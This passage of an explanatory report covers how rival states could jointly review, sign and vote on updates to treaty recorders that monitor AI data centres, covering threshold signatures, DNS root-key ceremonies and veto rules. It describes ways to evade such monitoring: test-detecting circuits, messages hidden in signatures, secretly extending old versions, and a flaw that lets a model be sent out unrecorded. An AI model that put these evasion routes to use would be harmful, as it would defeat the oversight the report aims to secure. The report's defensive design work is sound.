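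A would give the other approvers the changed source, the requirement behind the change and a list of every tool and setting. Under the NSA's rules, the record must also show who requested the change, who approved it, when and why. Reviewers from B, C and I would then read the source in small pieces, looking for unnecessary complexity, code that serves no current purpose and scripts that bring in unexpected files. Rivals have good reason to read each other's code closely, but an approver without its own FPGA engineers would have to rely on someone else's.

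Once the source is final, each approver could contribute a random number to the seed, so that A cannot search in advance for a placement that fools a detector. The approvers would then each build the bitstream separately, compare hashes, and check that the design is equivalent after each build step, as far as the format allows.

They would also run test vectors, which are inputs with known correct outputs. These are easy to make for a recorder, because any computer can calculate the correct hash of a packet. The NSA wants a test plan that measures how much of the code the tests reach and gives a reason for any part they miss. Each approver should keep some of its tests secret until the source is final. Otherwise, A could design a circuit that works correctly only when it detects a test, much as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

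A fixed waiting period between the final build and the first signature would give slower approvers time to finish. Thirty days might be reasonable for an ordinary update. But if versions expired every month, as the FlexHEG researchers suggest for early software, the parties would have to start reviewing the next version almost as soon as they had signed the last. They would also need a shorter period for urgent repairs, which a state with something to hide might exploit by calling its update urgent.

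An approver that refuses to sign should have to object in writing and identify the requirement or test that the file fails, or the line of code at fault. The other approvers could then try to reproduce the problem, which would make it harder to disguise an attempt to block a repair as caution. Some honest objections would still be vague, because a state may have learned of a flaw through intelligence it cannot share.

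After the review, the approvers have to protect the finished file. The NSA recommends storing it in isolation, requiring two people to authenticate before anyone can open it, and not letting any one person access both the file and its stored hash. Each approver should hash the file again immediately before signing, in case someone has swapped it since the review.

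## How are the signing keys made, divided and kept?

An approver signs the bitstream with a private key after its review, so joint authorization is only as secure as the way the keys are made and guarded.

States A, B and C and the inspectorate I can each keep their own key and have the loader count their signatures, as in the earlier example. Or they can create a single private key that none of them ever holds in full. Each gets a share of the key, and any three can use their shares to make one signature, called a threshold signature, which the loader checks against one public key.

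### Splitting a number into shares

Threshold signatures build on a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Three points determine a parabola, so a dealer can let any three of four people recover a secret by hiding it in a parabola and giving each person one point on the curve.

Suppose the secret is 5. The dealer picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and uses them to form

f(x) = 5 + x + 2x² (modulo 17)

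"Modulo 17" means keeping the remainder after dividing by 17. The secret is f(0). A receives the share f(1) = 8, B receives f(2) = 15, C receives f(3) = 9 and I receives f(4) = 7. For C, the sum is 5 + 3 + 18 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 9.

Any three holders can recover the secret by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results modulo 17. The weight of holder i, written λᵢ, is the product of xⱼ/(xⱼ − xᵢ) over the other two holders j. For A, B and C, the weights are 3, −3 and 1. The weighted sum is 3 × 8 − 3 × 15 + 9 = −12, which equals 5 modulo 17. For A, B and I, the weights modulo 17 are 14, 15 and 6. The weighted sum is 379, which also equals 5 modulo 17.

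Two shares reveal nothing about the secret. A and B know that the curve passes through 8 and 15, but each possible secret from 0 to 16 fits exactly one such curve. Real systems use a prime number of about 76 digits instead of 17, which makes guessing the secret practically impossible.

Shamir's method protects a key in storage, but the holders have to reassemble the key to sign with it in the ordinary way. Whoever controls the computer that reassembles it could keep a copy and later sign alone without the others noticing. The dealer, who chose the key, could do the same. Rival states would therefore have to agree on whose computer to trust with the complete key.

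### Making a key that nobody has seen

Distributed key generation needs no dealer. Each party picks its own secret, hides it in a curve and sends every other party one point from that curve. Each party then adds up the four points it holds, including the one from its own curve. The four curves below add up to the one above.

| Curve chosen by | Formula (modulo 17) | Point for A | Point for B | Point for C | Point for I |
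|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 + 4x + x² | 8 | 15 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 9 + 2x + 5x² | 16 | 16 | 9 | 12 |
| C | 6 + 11x + 12x² | 12 | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| I | 4 + x + x² | 6 | 10 | 16 | 7 |
| Sum, which is the final share | 5 + x + 2x² | 8 | 15 | 9 | 7 |

The joint secret is 3 + 9 + 6 + 4 = 22, which leaves 5, but each party knows only its own contribution.

C could sabotage the process by sending I a point that is not on C's curve. To prevent this, each party publishes gᵃ for every coefficient a of its curve. Here g is a public element of a mathematical group in which raising g to a power is easy but recovering the power from the result is infeasible. If C's coefficients are a₀, a₁ and a₂, then I checks that g raised to the point it received equals gᵃ⁰ × (gᵃ¹)⁴ × (gᵃ²)¹⁶. Multiplying the four parties' published values of gᵃ⁰ gives the joint public key, Y.

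The last party to publish could choose its values to its advantage after seeing everyone else's. The parties can prevent this by exchanging hashes of their values before revealing any of them. Each should also prove that it knows the secret exponent in its own gᵃ⁰.

### Signing in two rounds

FROST lets shareholders sign with their key shares without ever reassembling the key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies the signing process but leaves distributed key generation to other protocols. It was published as RFC 9591, part of the series that contains the internet's technical standards.

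FROST produces Schnorr signatures. An ordinary Schnorr signer has a private key s and a public key Y = gˢ. To sign a message, the signer picks a new random number r and computes R = gʳ. The signer hashes R, Y and the message together to get a number c, called the challenge, and computes z = r + c × s. The signature is the pair (R, z). Anyone can check it by testing whether gᶻ = R × Yᶜ. Because z is a sum, several people can each compute part of it.

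In round one, each signer i picks two random numbers, dᵢ and eᵢ, and publishes Dᵢ = g^dᵢ and Eᵢ = g^eᵢ. In round two, a coordinator, who needs no secrets, sends every signer the message and the complete list of published values. Each signer then computes:

- a binding factor ρᵢ, which is a hash of the signer's number, Y, the message and the list
- R, the product of Dⱼ × Eⱼ^ρⱼ over all the signers j
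- the challenge c, a hash of R, Y and the message
- its answer, zᵢ = dᵢ + eᵢ × ρᵢ + λᵢ × sᵢ × c, where sᵢ is its share

The coordinator adds the answers to get z. The binding factor ties each signer's random numbers to one message and one group of signers. Without it, a dishonest signer could open many sessions at once and combine the answers into a forgery.

Suppose A, B and C sign with the shares 8, 15 and 9, the challenge is 3, and their random parts dᵢ + eᵢρᵢ are 4, 11 and 6. Modulo 17, their answers are 8, 12 and 16, which add up to 36 ≡ 2. Someone with the whole key, 5, would have used r = 4 + 11 + 6 = 21 ≡ 4 and computed 4 + 3 × 5 = 19 ≡ 2. A, B and C get the same result without anyone calculating the key.

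The coordinator can check each answer against that signer's public values, so it can identify anyone who sends a wrong one. A signer can still stall the process, in which case the others must start again with someone else.

Signers must never reuse their random numbers, because doing so can reveal their keys. If an ordinary signer with the key 5 used r = 4 twice, a challenge of 3 would give z = 2 and a challenge of 7 would give z = 5. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 4s = 3, and s = 5 is the only solution modulo 17. A signing machine restored from a backup could reuse a random number this way.

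### Separate keys or a shared one?

A threshold signature does not show who made it. If A, B and holder I approve an update, the signature looks just like one from A, B and C. The signers could keep their individual answers as a record, but any three holders can calculate the fourth share. States A, B and C, whose shares are 8, 15 and 9, can work out that holder I has 7 and then fake a record showing that holder I took part. With separate keys, no coalition can sign for anyone else. Petrie and Aarne think evidence of which updates each stakeholder signed may be useful, and separate signatures provide it directly.

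Collusion also does more lasting damage when one key is split into shares than when each state has its own key. Three holders who pool their shares once can each keep the complete key and later act alone. Three states with separate keys must all keep cooperating to misuse them, unless they give each other their keys.

The shared key makes the device slightly simpler, since the loader stores one public key and checks one signature. Checking four signatures would add little work for a loader that already has to hash a 125-megabyte file. The shared key also makes signing more complex for the governments, which have to exchange messages in two rounds. With separate keys, they can sign offline and weeks apart.

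Sharing a key is most useful when a chip accepts only one, but FROST does not work with the AMD chips described earlier. *Two-Round Threshold Schnorr Signatures with FROST* (Goldberg and Wood, 2022), an early draft of the standard, describes signatures designed to be compatible with the internet standard for EdDSA, a Schnorr-type signature. AMD's chips check RSA, ECDSA or, in some newer families, LMS signatures. An ECDSA key can also be shared, but the signing formula divides by a secret random number, so the signers cannot simply add their parts together. In 2023, the custody company Fireblocks disclosed flaws in widely used threshold ECDSA protocols that could let an attacker extract the whole key.

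| | Separate keys | Shared key |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the update | Each signature identifies its key | Any three signers look alike |
| Work for the loader | Up to four checks and a count | One check |
| Change of members | Every device needs a new list of keys | The holders make new shares, and devices stay the same |
| Chip with one key slot | Needs a second loader that counts | Works if the chip's signature type can be shared |
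| Three members conspire | All three must keep taking part | Each can obtain the complete key |

For states that distrust each other, separate keys look clearly better for routine updates. A shared key is mainly worth considering for the slot that controls the loader, if the parties do not want to destroy that key.

### Signatures that resist quantum computers

An attacker with a quantum computer that could break RSA, ECDSA or FROST would not need any of the key shares, so dividing the key among the states would not stop the attack.

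The US standards institute, NIST, published two quantum-resistant signature standards in August 2024. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. At its middle security level, a signature is 3,309 bytes, so four would add about 13 kilobytes to an update. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, and its signatures range from about 8 to 50 kilobytes. NIST had already approved LMS, another hash-based scheme, in 2020.

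LMS builds its signatures from keys that each sign only once. It arranges their public halves in a tree of hashes and uses the hash at the top as the public key. A tree with ten levels allows 1,024 signatures, enough for 85 years of monthly updates. If the signer ever uses one of these keys for two different messages, an attacker may be able to forge a third. The signer has to keep a reliable count of the keys used, so restoring a module from an old backup is also dangerous here, because it can reset that count.

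Hash-based keys are hard to divide among several holders. Shares of a Schnorr signature add up to the full signature, but the hashes of several shares do not combine into the hash of the secret. The holders would have to compute every hash jointly without seeing its input, which is extremely slow for the hundreds or thousands of hashes in a signature. In faster methods, a dealer makes the key and prepares helper data in advance, but then the states again need a dealer they all trust.

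ML-DSA's central formula is also a random part plus a challenge times a secret, which makes it look easier to share, but the result must fall within a narrow range or it could leak information about the key. A signer discards results outside the range and tries again, needing about five attempts on average at the middle security level. If three signers each had to pass this test independently, all three would pass in only about one of every 125 attempts. Shamir's weights also cause a problem by turning the small numbers that ML-DSA needs into large ones.

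By 2025, cryptographers had published several threshold protocols whose signatures pass ordinary ML-DSA verification. Some work only for about six participants or fewer, which would be enough for A, B, C and I. These protocols are much newer than FROST, and treaty parties should be reluctant to rely on them yet. NIST has also been preparing a call for threshold schemes, revised in March 2025, that covers threshold versions of its own standard algorithms. NIST aims to collect and study designs, so any threshold standard would come later.

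States with separate keys can avoid all of this, since each signs with a standard algorithm. They could choose different algorithms so that a breakthrough against lattice-based cryptography would not let an attacker forge every state's signature, but the loader would then need code for each algorithm.

If a chip's built-in check accepts only LMS signatures, the parties can sign the loader in one joint session and then destroy the key, as in the earlier design. Dividing the key matters less in this case because the complete key would exist for perhaps an hour, in front of everyone.

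### How the internet guards its root key

The best public model for such a session comes from the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. The root key signs the keys that sign the top level of the system. Resolvers, the computers that look up names, store the root key's public half. Resolvers that check signatures reject any answer they cannot trace back to that key, much as a loader rejects an update without valid approvals.

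PTI, an affiliate of the internet coordinating body ICANN, operates the root zone key-signing key (KSK). IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles to use it. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness together open the safe room. Two safe controllers, one from each of two pairs, give access to the equipment and the deposit boxes. Three of seven crypto officers then open the boxes with their own physical keys and take out the credentials. These activate the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds the private key.

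IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires crypto officers to come from organisations independent of PTI, ICANN and Verisign, which maintains the root zone. It also sets the PIN of every smartcard to 11223344. Because the policy is public, the PIN provides no protection, and security depends on the boxes, the rooms and the people.

This three-of-seven rule differs from a threshold signature because the complete key sits inside the module and the officers only unlock it. Secret sharing protects the backups. Seven other people hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and five must take part to rebuild it. Each holder must prove every year that they still have their share.

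IANA calculates that, if 5 percent of trusted people were dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to collude would be less than one in a million. By the same reasoning, if each of four approvers had one official with a 5 percent chance of being dishonest, at least three would be dishonest about once in 2,100 cases. If each approver instead required three of its own seven officers to sign, the chance of dishonest officers controlling at least three approvers would fall to about one in 4.7 million. So each state should require a quorum of its own officers to sign. But the calculation assumes that people turn dishonest independently, and a government that wants to cheat can order all seven of its officers to sign.

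The ceremonies are also unusually open. At the ceremony on 12 August 2026 in El Segundo, California, the operators signed the keys for the last quarter of the year and destroyed two old security modules. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the script with that day's notes, footage from three cameras, the logs, and the signing computer's operating system with its hash. IANA (2026) reports that outside auditors have found no exceptions in the key's custody in sixteen consecutive audits.

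Treaty parties could copy most of this, but not the choice of locations. The other site, where IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) took place in April, is in Culpeper, Virginia, so both are in the United States. A rival state would worry that the US government could seize the modules or pressure the staff. With separate keys, each state could run its own site. The inspectorate could divide its sites and officers among several countries.

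### The key change of October 2026

The DNS has replaced its root key only twice, in 2018 and 2026, although ICANN originally planned a change every three years. The pandemic disrupted the ceremonies, and then a move to new security modules required a new key. Treaty parties could face the same problem if a maker of security modules closed down or lost their trust.

The operators spread the latest root key change over more than two years. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) recounts that they published the new key on a website in July 2024 and added it to the root zone in January 2025. Resolvers that update themselves trust a new key only after seeing it for 30 days. They should therefore have accepted this one from 10 February 2025, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. The new key began signing on 11 October 2026. At the August ceremony, the operators had also signed sets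 of keys for postponing or reversing the change in case of failure.

The change went largely to plan. Before it, more than 95 percent of the resolvers that report their status had accepted the new key. JPRS, the Japanese domain registry, wrote in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that ICANN had announced the change complete on 15 October and was still assessing reports of affected systems. The old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027.

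Some equipment still missed the new key. *ASUS missed the key* (Niiranen, 2026) describes a one-year-old router that, even with the maker's latest firmware, trusted only the old key 21 months after the new one appeared in the root zone. With signature checking turned on, the router rejected valid answers, and some websites and images failed to load. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* mentions an administrator's report that older mail servers could not look up signed domains, which left messages undelivered.

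A recorder that missed a key change could reject every later update in the same way, and a host that wanted to keep an old version might cause this deliberately. Nobody has a list of all the world's resolvers, but treaty parties would know where every device is, so they could install the new key alongside the old one and wait until each device confirmed it. Separate keys would also make one missed change less serious, because a recorder without A's new key could still accept an update signed by B, C and I.

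The next change is harder, because it replaces the algorithm as well as the key. ICANN plans to generate an ECDSA key in 2027 and retire the RSA key in 2029, Domain Brief reports. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) records twelve responses to the plan, ranging from broad support to technical concerns. ECDSA would not resist quantum computers any better than RSA. Its signatures are shorter, which helps DNS answers fit into small packets but doesn't matter for a bitstream, so a treaty should not follow ICANN in switching to ECDSA.

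### When members leave or keys go missing

The holders of a shared key can replace their shares without changing the key. They jointly create a random curve whose value at zero is 0, using the same method as for distributed key generation, and add its points to their shares. If the curve is 3x + x² and the arithmetic is modulo 17, the old shares 8, 15, 9 and 7 become 12, 8, 10 and 1. Any three new shares still give the key, 5, but a mixture of three old and new shares does not. A thief who steals one share before the replacement and two after it therefore cannot combine them to recover the key.

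Changing the members works similarly. Three current holders each multiply their share by its weight, then split the result among the new group with a fresh curve. Each new member adds up the pieces it receives to get its own share. The public key stays the same, so nobody has to touch the devices.

This convenience has a serious drawback, because the old shares still work together. If member I leaves and keeps its old share, 7, and A and B have secretly kept theirs, the three can still calculate 5 and sign updates that every device will accept. No state can prove that it has deleted its old share. If a member leaves on bad terms, the others should therefore install a new public key in every device, which gives up the main advantage of sharing a key.

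Loss is also more dangerous with a shared key. Under the three-of-four rule, losing two shares makes the key unusable, and a chip with no other valid key can never accept another update. Losing two separate keys causes the same deadlock if neither has been replaced, but one lost key is easy to replace because the other three approvers can sign a new list of keys.

According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), if the DNS root key were lost, its operators could not mark it as revoked, because that takes a signature from the lost key itself. People who run resolvers would have to add the new key by hand. The root key's operators promise an interim key within 48 hours and would give at least 30 days' notice before relying on the new one.

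**Theft** of one key gives the thief only one of the three required signatures, so the thief cannot authorize an update if the owner reports the loss before two more keys are stolen. A state may be reluctant to admit the loss to its rivals, so the treaty could require every state to replace its key on a fixed schedule, with no reason needed. IANA has a stricter rule for keys in transit. If the couriers lose track of a single backup card, everyone must treat the key as compromised and never use it.

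More backups of a signing key protect against its loss, but they give thieves more targets and make it harder for a state to show that it did not sign something.

Coercion matters most for the inspectorate. A state's officers are supposed to follow its orders, but the inspectorate's officers have passports, families and homes in countries that may press them to sign. The inspectorate could split its key among officers in several countries and use a threshold signature, so that the loader would still check only one key for I. The usual objection to threshold signatures, that nobody can tell who signed, is weaker here because the inspectorate as a whole is accountable for the signature, and its officers could keep a confidential record of who took part. The inspectorate could use FROST, a threshold signature scheme, today and move to a quantum-resistant version once the research has matured.

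### Messages hidden in signatures

A valid signature can also carry a secret message. Simmons, who designed the seismic station with two signing units, recognised this in the 1970s while studying signed sensors for missile silos. A few hidden bits could have revealed to the other side which silos held missiles.

The simplest way to hide data in signatures is trial and error. A Schnorr signer can choose any random number r, and each choice gives a different signature. To send one hidden byte, the signer keeps trying until a signature starts with that byte, which takes 256 attempts on average. A verification device that signed one record a second could leak 86,400 bytes a day. At that rate, it could leak a 32-byte encryption key in 32 seconds, although a terabyte-sized model would take more than 30,000 years.

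An accomplice who knows the device's private key can receive far more data, because the device can use r itself as the message. In the earlier example, z was 2, the challenge was 3 and the key was 5, so the accomplice can calculate r = 2 − 3 × 5 = −13, which is 4 modulo 17. With keys of normal size, r can carry about 31 bytes per signature.

Deterministic signatures only partly prevent a signer from hiding messages in signatures. In EdDSA, the signer computes r by hashing a secret with the message, so an honest signer always produces the same signature for the same message. But someone who has only the public key cannot check that the signer followed this rule. RSA with the older standard padding does prevent hidden messages, because each message has only one valid signature, but it does not resist quantum computers. LMS is worse than either on this point, because every signature includes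 a random value, typically 32 bytes long, that a dishonest signer could replace with a hidden message.

Determinism is also dangerous in a threshold signature, because it could let a single malicious participant recover the key. Goldberg and Wood therefore made FROST's signing random. If an honest signer derived its random numbers only from the message and its share, a malicious participant could request several signatures on one message and change its own contribution each time. The challenge would change while the honest signer's random numbers stayed the same, which is the mistake that revealed the key 5 above.

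Alternatively, the device and the host's equipment can generate the randomness jointly. Suppose the device picks 9 and sends g⁹. The host's equipment then picks 12, and the device must sign with r = 9 + 12 = 21, which reduces to 4. Before releasing the signature, the host's equipment checks that R equals g⁹ × g¹². The device cannot control the result because it commits to 9 before it receives the host's number, and the host cannot calculate the private key because it never learns 9. A dishonest device could still refuse to finish whenever the result was unfavorable, so the host should record every failed attempt. In FROST, the signers can get similar protection by exchanging hashes of their Dᵢ and Eᵢ before revealing them.

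Signatures could also carry hidden messages into the device. The approvers sign an update only after the review, so reviewers test the circuit without seeing the signatures. An approver that had hidden a function in the circuit without the others noticing could activate it with a pattern in its own signature. The loader can prevent this by storing the signatures where the new circuit cannot read them.

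## Who gets a vote, who gets a veto, and what if they disagree?

Guarding the keys well ensures that each signature comes from the right approver. The loader's voting rule determines whether an approver can block a change or only record an objection.

An appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares the main options. It covers FlexHEG processors, which can restrict an AI chip as well as report on it, but most of the rules could also apply to a network recorder. In the basic version, a few major states or blocs must all sign every update. Each update expires after a time stated in the file, but a smaller group of approvers can extend it if the full group cannot agree on the next one.

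### How many refusals block a change?

Under a k-of-n rule, an update passes if at least k of the n approvers sign it. Blocking it therefore takes n − k + 1 refusals, which leaves only k − 1 approvers to sign. *International Security Applications* gives the number as n − k, which is one too low. In the three-of-four example, n − k is 1, but if one approver refuses, the other three can still pass the update.

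| Signatures required (of four) | Refusals that block a change | Who can overrule host state A | If one approver loses its key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Any two of the others | The others can replace it |
| 3 | 2 | B, C and I together | The others can replace it |
| 4 | 1 | Nobody | No update can pass, not even a new list of keys |

Suppose B, C and I want the recorder to put fewer packets into each hash so that spot checks take less work. A objects that the inspecting side could then guess short messages. The other three sign anyway, and the loader in A's data centre accepts the new circuit because the rule gives the host no special weight. A could still keep the file out of the building or cut the power, but the others could treat obstructing a validly approved update as a breach of the treaty.

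If the rule required all four signatures, A's refusal would block the update. *International Security Applications* favours this arrangement partly because it makes rule changes depend on real agreement about risks, and partly because major states would probably insist on a veto whatever the formal rule. Smaller states could form a bloc that acts as a single approver.

Unanimity favors whatever is already on the device, because any approver can block a change. The approver most willing to take risks can block a new restriction, and the most cautious one can block the lifting of an old one. Adding approvers also slows updates. If each of four approvers had an independent 90 percent chance of signing a good update on time, all four would do so 66 percent of the time, and at least three would do so 95 percent of the time. With ten approvers, all would sign on time only 35 percent of the time.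 Governments do not decide independently, so these figures are only a rough guide.

### Unequal votes and unequal changes

States could also hold different numbers of votes, and *International Security Applications* suggests that even a large multinational company might have the leverage to negotiate a vote. Suppose the two main rivals (A and B) have two votes each, a smaller state (C) and the inspectorate (I) have one each, and an update needs five of the six votes. Blocking an update then takes 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 votes, so A and B each have a veto, while C and I can block an update only together.

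A state might accept a voting rule without a veto if it could not predict whether it would be in the majority or the minority. It might even welcome the rule as protection against another state that was gaining too much power. This seems more plausible for mid-ranking states than for the United States or China, which both know they would be the main targets of such votes.

The rule could also depend on where the device is, so that updating a recorder requires the host state's signature plus any two others. No state could then be outvoted on changes to equipment on its own soil. But each host could also veto repairs to the recorder that monitors it, which it has more reason to leave broken than any other.

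Petrie and Aarne would require a supermajority to replace the whole system but only a smaller majority to adjust a setting within an agreed range. This would save time on routine changes, but changing even one setting, such as the number of packets per hash, can do serious harm.

It would be safer to require approval from whichever side a change could hurt. The host would have to sign a change to a setting that reveals more about it, and the inspecting side would have to sign one that records less. The loader could enforce this rule for numeric settings by checking whether a value has gone up or down. That check would not work for a whole new circuit, which would therefore need both sides' approval. The approvers could also divide authority by region of the chip, if the hardware kept those regions separate.

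### When a version expires

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that, to stop owners from keeping an old version, the processor should block the AI chip unless it receives regular updates, for example every three months. The interval would be adjustable.

If every approver must sign the next version and one refuses, every device locks when the current version expires, including devices in countries outside the dispute. *International Security Applications* calls this holding the system hostage. The approver could demand almost anything in return for its signature, and it would have the most leverage if it had secretly found a way to keep its own chips running.

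The proposed solution is to require fewer signatures to extend the life of the current version than to approve a new one. The rule might require a single signature or a majority. Choosing the threshold involves a trade-off, because approvers could also extend a version for bad reasons.

| Signatures needed to extend (of four) | Who can keep an old version alive | Who can force a lockdown by refusing |
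|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one approver | Only all four |
| 2 | Any two | Any three |
| 3 | Any three | Any two |
| 4 | Only all four | Any one approver |

If an extension needs signatures from e of the n approvers, n − e + 1 refusals can block it. The sizes of the smallest group that can extend and the smallest group that can force a lockdown therefore add up to n + 1, which is five here. Requiring more signatures makes extensions harder to abuse but lockdowns easier to abuse. With only three approvers, a majority rule for extensions lets any two of them threaten the third.

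Easy extensions also help whoever prefers the old version. Suppose a new version needs all four signatures and an extension needs only one. An approver that likes the current rules can refuse every new version and extend the old one indefinitely. The treaty could limit the number of extensions per version, but the threat of a lockdown would return once they ran out.

One argument for the power to force a lockdown is that AI development would go ahead only with the consent of all the major parties. The power might also help weaker states win a share of the benefits or a higher standard of safety. According to *International Security Applications*, this would be more workable if the veto covered only chips used for research and development, while chips that run finished AI systems, especially critical ones, followed separate, fixed rules. Otherwise, a dispute over research could shut down a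 hospital's software.

### An old version kept alive in secret

If an extension needs only one signature, a state can also approve a new rule and quietly exempt itself. Suppose the four approvers learn of a new danger and all sign version 8, which is stricter than version 7. State A installs version 8 in the data centres that everyone watches, but it also signs an extension of version 7 and loads it onto devices in another data centre.

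Those devices have a valid version and a valid extension, and they cannot detect that version 8 exists. The version counter does not help, because it increases only when a device installs the newer version, which these devices never do.

*International Security Applications* offers three remedies, which the parties could combine. One is to require more signatures for an extension, so that A would need accomplices, but this makes it easier to force a lockdown.

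They could also have every device report its version remotely and prevent it from returning to an older one. A might smuggle some chips to a secret data centre and claim they could not report because they had been lost in transit. This excuse is more plausible for thousands of AI chips than for network recorders. Each recorder belongs on a particular cable in a known building, so inspectors would know where to look if one failed to report.

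The last remedy would control signing by keeping each approver's private key inside a tamper-protected processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two versions for overlapping periods. If A's signature on version 8 carried the number 12 and its next public signature carried the number 14, the others could ask to see number 13. But they might wait months for that next signature. The method also fails if A has a second copy of the key in a module that keeps its own count, and states need backups of their keys. The paper leaves the details to further research.

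### Fallback rules and promises about the future

Instead of locking completely, an expired device could return to a baseline, a permanent set of restrictive rules that nobody can take away. *International Security Applications* compares this to a bill of rights. The baseline might allow any computation on a small group of chips with limited network connections, along with work that the authorities had permanently approved, such as running a model they had found to be safe.

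With a generous enough baseline, the parties might not need extensions, because letting a version expire would no longer be a disaster. States might also accept majority voting more readily if they could fall back on the baseline after losing a vote. But according to the paper, a baseline will probably be very hard to build into early versions, and major states are unlikely to accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely. Petrie and Aarne add that the level is hard to choose, because the treaty loses control over the chips if the baseline allows too much, and the baseline is almost the same as a lockdown if it allows too little.

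For a recorder, the baseline could be a simple circuit that all the approvers had reviewed in advance. It might hash all traffic at one agreed setting and do nothing else. The inspecting side would still get some evidence during a dispute, and the host would know the most that the device could reveal. But a host that preferred the simple circuit could block every replacement.

Another option is a ratchet, which allows the rules to become looser but never stricter. The parties could do this by making updates optional, because owners would install only the ones that gave them more freedom. No later coalition could then surprise an owner with an intrusive requirement, such as regular contact with a central office. But the parties also could not tighten the rules when they learned of a new danger, or force anyone to install a security patch.

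A ratchet makes the most sense if the first rules are very strict. After a serious AI incident, states might ban all large computations and then add exceptions as they learned which ones were safe. Even then, better algorithms could eventually make computations below the original limit dangerous. With a recorder, it isn't clear which changes loosen the rules, since putting more packets into each hash helps the host but hinders the inspecting side.

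The approvers might also want to rule out some future changes, such as rules that single out one state. *International Security Applications* doubts that anyone could define such a ban precisely enough for a machine to enforce. A loader could enforce a numerical limit, such as a minimum setting for packets per hash, but a new circuit could ignore that setting without the loader detecting it. The limit would protect the host against a change to the settings, but not against a majority that could replace the circuit.

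### Devices that report and devices that enforce

Most of these difficulties come from forcing owners to update. Petrie and Aarne argue that a device that only reports does not need forced updates, because each report identifies the rules under which the device produced it. If A keeps version 7 after the others have moved to version 8, its signed records will show this, so A cannot pass them off as version 8 records. The inspecting side can refuse version 7 records after a certain date and treat the data centre as unchecked.

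An enforcing device is different because its owner could keep the old version to exceed a new limit on training runs. The device therefore needs an expiry date or a regularly renewed licence. Shorter licences bring new rules into force sooner but make more work for operators. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering frequent licences through a data diode, a link that physically allows data to travel only one way, so that nothing can leave the data centre through it.

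Licences can be as specific as a single workload. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes chips that would run a workload only if a verifier had signed it. A party that could withhold such a signature would have a say in the data centre's daily work as well as its updates.

For a recorder, voluntary updates remove much of the hostage problem. If the approvers cannot agree, the old version keeps running and the AI chips are unaffected. But this works only if the device reports its version truthfully, which a doctored device would not do. The inspecting side could also abuse its right to reject old records, for example by announcing a deadline that the host could not meet. A treaty would need to specify how much notice the inspecting side must give.

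*International Security Applications* predicts that agreements relying on reporting would be more stable on the whole, because quick detection keeps a cheater's lead small. If the devices enforced the rules instead, a state that had secretly broken its own devices could race ahead while its rivals' chips remained restricted. But an agreement that relies on reporting could collapse very quickly, because every party would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips.

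### How treaties change their technical details

Arms control treaties have long separated technical changes from changes to the agreement itself. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an amendment takes effect only if a majority of all member states vote for it at a special conference, no state votes against it, and every state that voted for it then ratifies it.

Administrative and technical changes to the annexes are easier to make. The head of the treaty organisation has 60 days to assess a proposal, and its Executive Council has 90 days from receiving it to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change, it passes unless a member state objects within another 90 days. The change normally takes effect 180 days after the head announces its approval. An uncontested change can take about a year, four times the three-month life suggested for a FlexHEG update.

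A single objection sends the proposal to the next conference of all the members, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus. One state can therefore delay a technical change but needs allies to block it. The first additions to the Convention's lists of chemicals, which covered the Novichok nerve agents, took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal in October 2018.

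Recorder approvers could borrow this idea, but a loader cannot count silence as consent because it needs actual signatures. The treaty could require each approver to sign after the objection period ends, or it could let the inspectorate sign for those who stayed silent. With the second option, everyone would have to trust the inspectorate to report the silence honestly.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also excludes some technical provisions from its easier procedure for making changes, including parts of its rules on confidential information and on inspections that one state demands of another. These are the provisions where a small change could expose a state most. A recorder treaty could likewise exclude any setting that affects what the device reveals.

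The nuclear test-ban treaty has almost the same procedure, but it does not apply to the treaty's rules on on-site inspections. The treaty has never entered into force, so nobody has used the procedure. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, a joint US–Russian commission could change technical provisions without a formal amendment if the change did not affect either side's substantive rights. Both sides had to agree, so each could veto even small changes.

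*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft AI treaty that combines these approaches. The United States and China form an Executive Council, which other states might join later. A technical body updates the methods for checking how data centres use their chips, but either Council member can veto its decisions. Amendments need only the Council's consensus, so the other member states would be bound by changes they could not vote on.

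In an emergency, the head of the technical body can act alone to change the limits on training runs, the size of chip clusters that the treaty regulates and the boundaries of banned research. Each change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. This power does not cover verification methods, so an urgent repair to a recorder would have to go through the normal process. The draft also requires operators to switch off AI chips if the technical body decides it can no longer verify their use. A serious flaw in the recorders could therefore shut down data centres until the two governments agreed on a repair.

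### An urgent repair

Suppose engineers in B discover that a certain malformed packet makes every recorder skip the next few minutes of traffic. That is long enough to send out a large AI model, so a thirty-day review would be much too slow.

Asking for approval is dangerous because B has to describe the flaw to the other approvers. Under unanimity, B must tell A, the state most able to exploit the flaw, before A has agreed to repair it. Under the three-of-four rule, B could get approval from I and C first, and A would learn of the flaw only when the repair arrived. That would protect the inspecting side, but A would have to accept a circuit it had not been able to examine.

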